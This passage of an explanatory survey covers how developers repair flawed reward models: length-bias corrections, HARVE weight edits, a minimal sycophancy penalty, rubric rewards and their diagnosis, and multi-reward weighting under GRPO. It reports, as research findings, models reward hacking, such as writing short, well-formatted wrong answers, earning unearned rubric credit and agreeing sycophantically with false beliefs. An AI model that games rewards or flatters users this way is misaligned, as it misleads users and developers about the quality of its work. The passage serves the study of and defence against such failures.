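If a reward is a weighted sum of features, a developer can repair it only by changing the weights. Setting an irrelevant feature's weight to zero fixes contamination, giving a missing quality a weight fixes deficiency, and changing the ratios between weights fixes distortion. In practice the repairs differ because they need different measurements. A developer only has to count words to remove length from a reward, but adding accuracy requires someone to find out whether the answer is true.

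The label can also lead to the wrong repair. In the earlier example of a scorer that couldn't measure accuracy, length got a positive weight although the raters didn't care about it. This looks like contamination, but subtracting length from the reward makes it follow the target less closely. If the developer instead adds a good measure of accuracy to the scorer, the weight on length falls to zero without a separate correction.

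### Subtracting length

An early correction for length adjusted test scores rather than rewards. AlpacaEval is a test in which a language model judges whether one model's answers beat another's. In 2024 Dubois and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdicts from the model under test, the prompt and the difference in length between the two answers. They then used it to predict the win rate if the answers were equally long. Suppose a model's longer answers win 73 percent of the time, which is log-odds of 1.0, and the length term contributes 0.8 of this. The corrected log-odds are 0.2, a win rate of 55 percent.

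*ODIN* (2024) moved the subtraction into the reward model. Its reward model has two outputs, $r^Q$ for quality and $r^L$ for length, and training fits their sum to the raters' choices in the usual way. Training also minimizes

$$|\rho(r^Q, L)| - \rho(r^L, L),$$

where $L$ is the length of the response and $\rho$ is a correlation. This pushes the quality output's correlation with length towards zero and the length output's towards one. The developer then discards $r^L$ and trains the policy on $r^Q$ alone. At a given length, the resulting policies scored higher than policies trained on an ordinary reward with a fixed penalty per token, although that penalty helped too.

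A reward that is uncorrelated with length still depends on length if length goes with something valuable. Take the earlier reward $0.6\,d + 0.2\,\ell$, where useful detail $d$ and length $\ell$ have a correlation of 0.5, and suppose the designers want only detail:

| Correction | Reward | Correlation with length | Correlation with the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.6\,d + 0.2\,\ell$ | 0.69 | 0.97 |
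| Remove the weight on length | $0.6\,d$ | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Remove the correlation with length | $0.6\,d - 0.3\,\ell$ | 0 | 0.87 |

The last reward is what *ODIN*'s method would produce here if it worked perfectly. It penalizes length, and it follows the target less closely than the uncorrected reward does. Subtracting anything up to $0.35\,\ell$ improves the original reward, and subtracting more makes it worse. A developer who can't measure detail can't know where that limit is.

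A correction can also work on pooled data but fail among answers to the same prompt, which are the ones optimization compares. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a 2025 method by Huang and colleagues that fits a curve to the relation between length and reward, then subtracts the curve. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* supports using a curve, since it reports that the relation is not a straight line. Across all AlpacaEval answers, the average size of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, however, four of the five reward models had negative correlations afterward, and in three of them the correlation was larger in size than before the correction. On grade-school mathematics, all five correlations were positive after the correction, and one model's accuracy under best-of-N fell by 3.6 points.

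Lamparth and colleagues recommend repeating a harmful correction at partial strength to find out whether it was too strong. If some fraction of it improves the true outcome, the full correction went too far, but if no fraction does, the correction was removing something the designers wanted.

### Editing the reward model's weights

HARVE, a method that Liu and colleagues propose alongside their pairs of legal answers, needs no retraining. It edits $\eta$, the list of weights that turns a response's internal representation into a reward. Liu and colleagues collect pairs in which the reward model scored a flawed answer above a sound one. For each kind of flaw, they average the difference between the two representations, which gives a direction. If $P$ is the projection onto the space that these directions span, the edited weights are

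$$\eta_{\text{new}} = \eta - \alpha P\eta.$$

When $\alpha = 1$, the reward no longer depends on those directions. Liu and colleagues chose values between 1.1 and 2.5, so every edited model penalizes what it used to reward. At 2.5, the penalty is 1.5 times as strong as the original preference.

HARVE raised the share of targeted pairs in which the sound answer scored higher from 62 to 86 percent, averaged over the eight reward models in the HARVE paper's results table. The paper's text reports a somewhat smaller gain of 21 points. Fine-tuning on similar examples reached 70 percent. Three of the eight models got slightly worse on the flaws that HARVE did not target. The paper does not use the edited rewards in training or in best-of-N sampling.

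Some of the flaws in the HARVE data are omissions, such as missing steps of legal reasoning or missing caveats. Subtraction can therefore repair what looks like deficiency, but only if the reward model scores answers with the omission higher. If the reward has no weight along a direction, $P\eta$ is zero and the edit changes nothing, however large $\alpha$ is. For example, HARVE can reverse a preference for answers without caveats, but it can't make a reward model favor caveats if they have no effect on its score.

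Other repairs don't depend on whether a fault is called deficiency or contamination. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) describes Crome, which targets both faults by training a reward model on altered responses so that it learns to tell real improvements in quality from changes of style. Using an ensemble of reward models also reduces reward hacking but does not eliminate it, because the models often share the same errors.

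### The smallest penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues worked out the smallest correction for sycophancy. They require that the optimized policy agree with a user's false belief no more often than the base policy does. They then choose the policy that meets this condition and is closest in KL divergence to the ordinary optimized policy.

Suppose the base policy agrees with probability $p$. Let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the averages of $e^{\beta r}$ over its agreeing and correcting answers, where $\beta$ is the optimization pressure. Optimization multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales, so the odds of agreement become

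$$\frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{m_1}{m_0}.$$

If $m_1$ is no larger than $m_0$, agreement has not increased and there is nothing to correct. Otherwise the odds have to come down by a factor of $m_1/m_0$. The cheapest way is to make every agreeing answer less likely by that same factor relative to the corrections. Favouring some agreeing answers over others would move the policy further without making agreement any rarer. Subtracting $\lambda$ from the reward of every agreeing answer divides its weight by $e^{\beta\lambda}$, so the right penalty is

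$$\lambda = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}.$$

This penalty depends on the optimization pressure. In the earlier example, every agreeing answer had a reward of 1, while one correction in a hundred had a reward of 3 and the rest had 0. The formula gives a penalty of 0.83 at $\beta = 1$, 0.19 at $\beta = 2$ and none at $\beta = 3$, where optimization already favors the rare high-reward corrections over agreement. A developer who set the penalty under weak pressure and then optimized harder would overcorrect.

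The penalty applies only when the user's belief is false, so the developer must both detect agreement and know which beliefs are false. Knowing this requires a measure of truth, which a deficient reward lacks. Penalizing all agreement would avoid this requirement, but it would also lower the reward for agreeing with users who are right. Shapira and colleagues add that agreement is often implicit, so any detector will make mistakes, and a policy may learn to exploit them.

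They proved that the correction is the smallest possible but did not test it in training. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who subtracted a measure of agreement from a reward and found less sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. The correction also only stops sycophancy from increasing and does not remove what the base policy already had.

### Adding what is missing

The usual way to add qualities to a reward is to write a rubric. A language model checks each item, and in the version that *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses, the reward is the weighted share of items that the response satisfies:

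$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}, \qquad s_k = 0 \text{ or } 1.$$

The checker in a rubric-based reward can give credit that a response hasn't earned, for example by accepting an answer that mentions the right topic without making the required claim. This is mostly contamination. The rubric can also lack an item that matters, which is deficiency. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated these two failures by training small models on medical and scientific questions with a weak checker and a strong one.

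The strong checker greatly reduced the unearned credit. In the medical runs, Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of newly credited items that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. That share rose from 39 to 65 percent during training with the weak checker, but stayed between 15 and 21 percent with the strong one.

The strong checker did not make up for what the rubrics left out. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of medical prompts when it applied the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 percent when it judged without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

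Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a reason for this. In their rubrics, 90.2 percent of the total weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6 percent went to checking that claims were true or that something was absent. Listing what a good answer should contain is easier than listing all the ways it could mislead or ramble. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the rubrics, and they trained only one model in each setting.

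Several methods from 2026 change the rubric instead of the checker. *Rubric Dropout* omits a random subset of items at each training step, *MetaRubric* revises and reweights items in response to the policy's errors, and *RubricArmor* repairs items before training starts.

### Is every fixed rubric incomplete?

*CARMO* has a language model write new criteria for each prompt, and argues for this partly with the theorem mentioned earlier, that every finite list of criteria misses some possible target. The proof starts with any property of responses that no weighted sum of the criteria can reproduce. Subtracting the best-fitting weighted sum from that property leaves a remainder that is uncorrelated with every criterion. If this remainder is the target, the rubric predicts none of it.

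Because the proof builds the target around the rubric, it doesn't show that a rubric misses a target somebody already had, such as the one a hospital has for medical advice. For example, if the property is how often a response uses the letter k, the constructed target is the number of k's beyond what the rubric would predict, and missing that target isn't a flaw in the rubric.

"Misses" also has a narrow meaning here, because the theorem covers only weighted sums. Suppose a rubric has one criterion $c$, whose scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The target $c^2 - 1$ is uncorrelated with $c$, although anyone who knows $c$ can calculate it exactly.

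The theorem also does not support writing new criteria for each prompt. If *CARMO* writes five criteria, every response still gets five scores, and the same construction produces a target that is uncorrelated with all five. Better reasons for using the method are that different tasks need different criteria and that it reportedly improves results by 2.1 percent on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. *CARMO* presents the theorem as an insight into how fixed criteria can fail, not as a refutation of their use in practice.

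### Diagnosing a damaged rubric

A developer would like to know whether a rubric is incomplete before training on it. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) made copies of 60 expert-written rubrics and damaged the copies in known ways, for instance by deleting criteria, duplicating them or making them easier to exploit. They then calculated 17 signals for each rubric, many adapted from methods psychologists use to check the content of tests.

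One of these is Lawshe's content validity ratio, from 1975. If $n$ of $N$ judges call a criterion essential, the ratio is

$$\frac{n - N/2}{N/2},$$

so a criterion that four of five judges consider essential gets 0.6. The judges here were five expert personas played by GPT-5.5. Two other signals correspond to Messick's pair. One compares how a rubric spreads its weight over the task's objectives with the spread that the simulated experts recommended. The other, which Aich and colleagues call "contamination", is the share of weight on background or irrelevant criteria.

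A simple classifier used the changes in the signals to predict which of eight kinds of damage a rubric had. It was right 75.0 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing. Claude Opus 4.8, which read the rubrics and named the fault directly, was right 56.7 percent of the time and recognized only 18 percent of the undamaged rubrics as sound.

That comparison favours the classifier, which had the difference between each damaged rubric and its undamaged original, while Claude had only the rubric itself. The advantage matters most for deficiency, because deleted criteria showed up largely as a list shorter than the original, and a developer whose rubric is missing criteria has no complete version to compare it with. Aich and colleagues acknowledge that a diagnosis outside their experiment would need norms from many other rubrics.

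Distortion needed a separate test because 16 of the 17 signals did not respond when Aich and colleagues moved weight from essential criteria to others without changing any wording. They also compared the order of the weights with the order of the simulated experts' votes. Of the 48 original rubrics that they could score this way, 10 tended to give more weight to less essential criteria. The human experts may have made mistakes, or GPT-5.5's judgments may have differed from theirs. Aich and colleagues did not train a policy on the damaged rubrics, so their results don't show which kinds of damage do the most harm.

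### Reweighting, and why small weights can fail

Changing the weights in a reward doesn't always change what a policy learns, so distortion isn't necessarily the easiest fault to repair, even though the reward already has all the right elements.

In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Yuan, Fan and colleagues trained a model on mathematics with three equally weighted rewards, for a correct answer, the right format and an acceptable length. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973, while the accuracy reward fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The model had learned to write short, well-formatted, wrong answers, which earn two points out of three.

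A correct answer in the right format and length would have earned all three rewards, so the sum still ranked the best response first. The problem was how the policy learned from the sum. Suppose GRPO draws eight responses to a hard question and none is correct, but four are short and well formatted. Those four get rewards of 2 and the others get 0, which GRPO standardizes to advantages of +1 and −1. If the developer cuts the weights on format and length to a tenth, the rewards become 0.2 and 0, but the advantages are still +1 and −1. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-Reward Hacking* that a small weight therefore gives no protection on questions the policy can't yet solve.

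They also prove, for a simplified model of GRPO, that a policy trained on two equally treated rewards ends up optimizing for whichever is easier to get. In the simplest case, no response can earn both rewards. If the two rewards are for brevity and correctness, optimizing for brevity always earns 1, while optimizing for correctness earns 1 with probability $\rho$. Brevity has the higher expected reward even if $\rho$ is 0.95.

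In one of their experiments, a 4-billion-parameter model got one reward for correct answers to mathematics problems and another for responses under 200 tokens:

| Reward | Problems solved within four attempts | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 |
| Equal weights | 22.0% | 9 |
| 0.9 for correctness, 0.1 for brevity | 21.3% | 9 |
| Brevity counts only if the answer is correct | 58.1% | 175 |

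Nine tokens is enough for a bare guess. In another setting, where the second reward was a bonus for negative answers, the 0.9 and 0.1 weights did protect this model. They did not protect a smaller model, which ended up giving negative answers nearly every time at every weight Li and colleagues tried, though smaller weights delayed this.

The last row of the table uses a different formula. With $C$ for correctness and $B$ for brevity, both 0 or 1, it is

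$$R = C\,\frac{1+\lambda B}{1+\lambda}.$$

A wrong answer gets no reward, however short it is. This is probably closer to what designers want, since a short wrong answer is seldom better than a long one. No choice of weights for $C$ and $B$ alone can produce this rule, so the repair is to add a term for their combination, as with hedging about the pumpkin.

Another approach is to let the weights change during training. Yuan and colleagues raise the weight of any reward that is lagging, unstable or no longer improving. A 4-billion-parameter model averaged 55.9 percent accuracy on three mathematics tests before training, 37.5 percent after training with fixed weights and 60.7 percent after training with changing ones. However, its format score was lower with changing weights, at 70.2 compared with 94.4 for fixed weights. Fixed weights don't always reduce accuracy. A different model's accuracy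 rose from 8.5 to 15.9 percent with fixed weights and to 18.6 percent with changing ones.

### Does curing one fault move the pressure elsewhere?

The covariance formula predicts side effects from any subtraction. If a developer subtracts $c\,\ell$ from the reward, then under weak pressure the average of another feature $g$ changes by

$$-\beta c\,\mathrm{Cov}_0(g, \ell)$$

relative to optimization against the original reward. Whatever tends to accompany short answers becomes more common, even though the developer never touched it.

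Lamparth and colleagues measured a case of this. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO against a recent reward model and subtracted a penalty for each token. The strongest penalty shortened the average response from 204 tokens, the average with no penalty, to 170, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without the penalty had changed neither confidence nor TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty was responsible.

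They think the pressure moved from length to confidence, because a policy that has to be brief drops its hedges and reward models score confident answers higher. This fits the rise in confidence, but accuracy may have fallen for a simpler reason: shorter answers left the model less room to reason. In that case, some of the length was useful, and the length penalty removed valid signal as well as moving the pressure to confidence.

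Sycophancy did not change significantly in the training experiment, though one might have expected an increase. In a separate analysis of 14,375 replies to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a penalty on length should favour them. But these replies came from other models and concerned personal disputes, so the link between brevity and agreement may not hold for the model and prompts in the training experiment.

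Adding criteria to a reward can also shift the optimization pressure. Yao and colleagues gave credit for naming things in an image, which encouraged lists of objects. The rubrics in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment made responses more complete but less correct.

Developers rarely check whether a repair has replaced one bias with another. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published repairs and found none described in enough detail to rule this out. For twelve of them, the published results showed that the trained policy had improved, but not what had happened to the other irrelevant features. Lamparth and colleagues recommend optimizing at least two different base policies against the repaired reward, and recording length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. Even then, a developer can miss a shift to a feature nobody thought to record.
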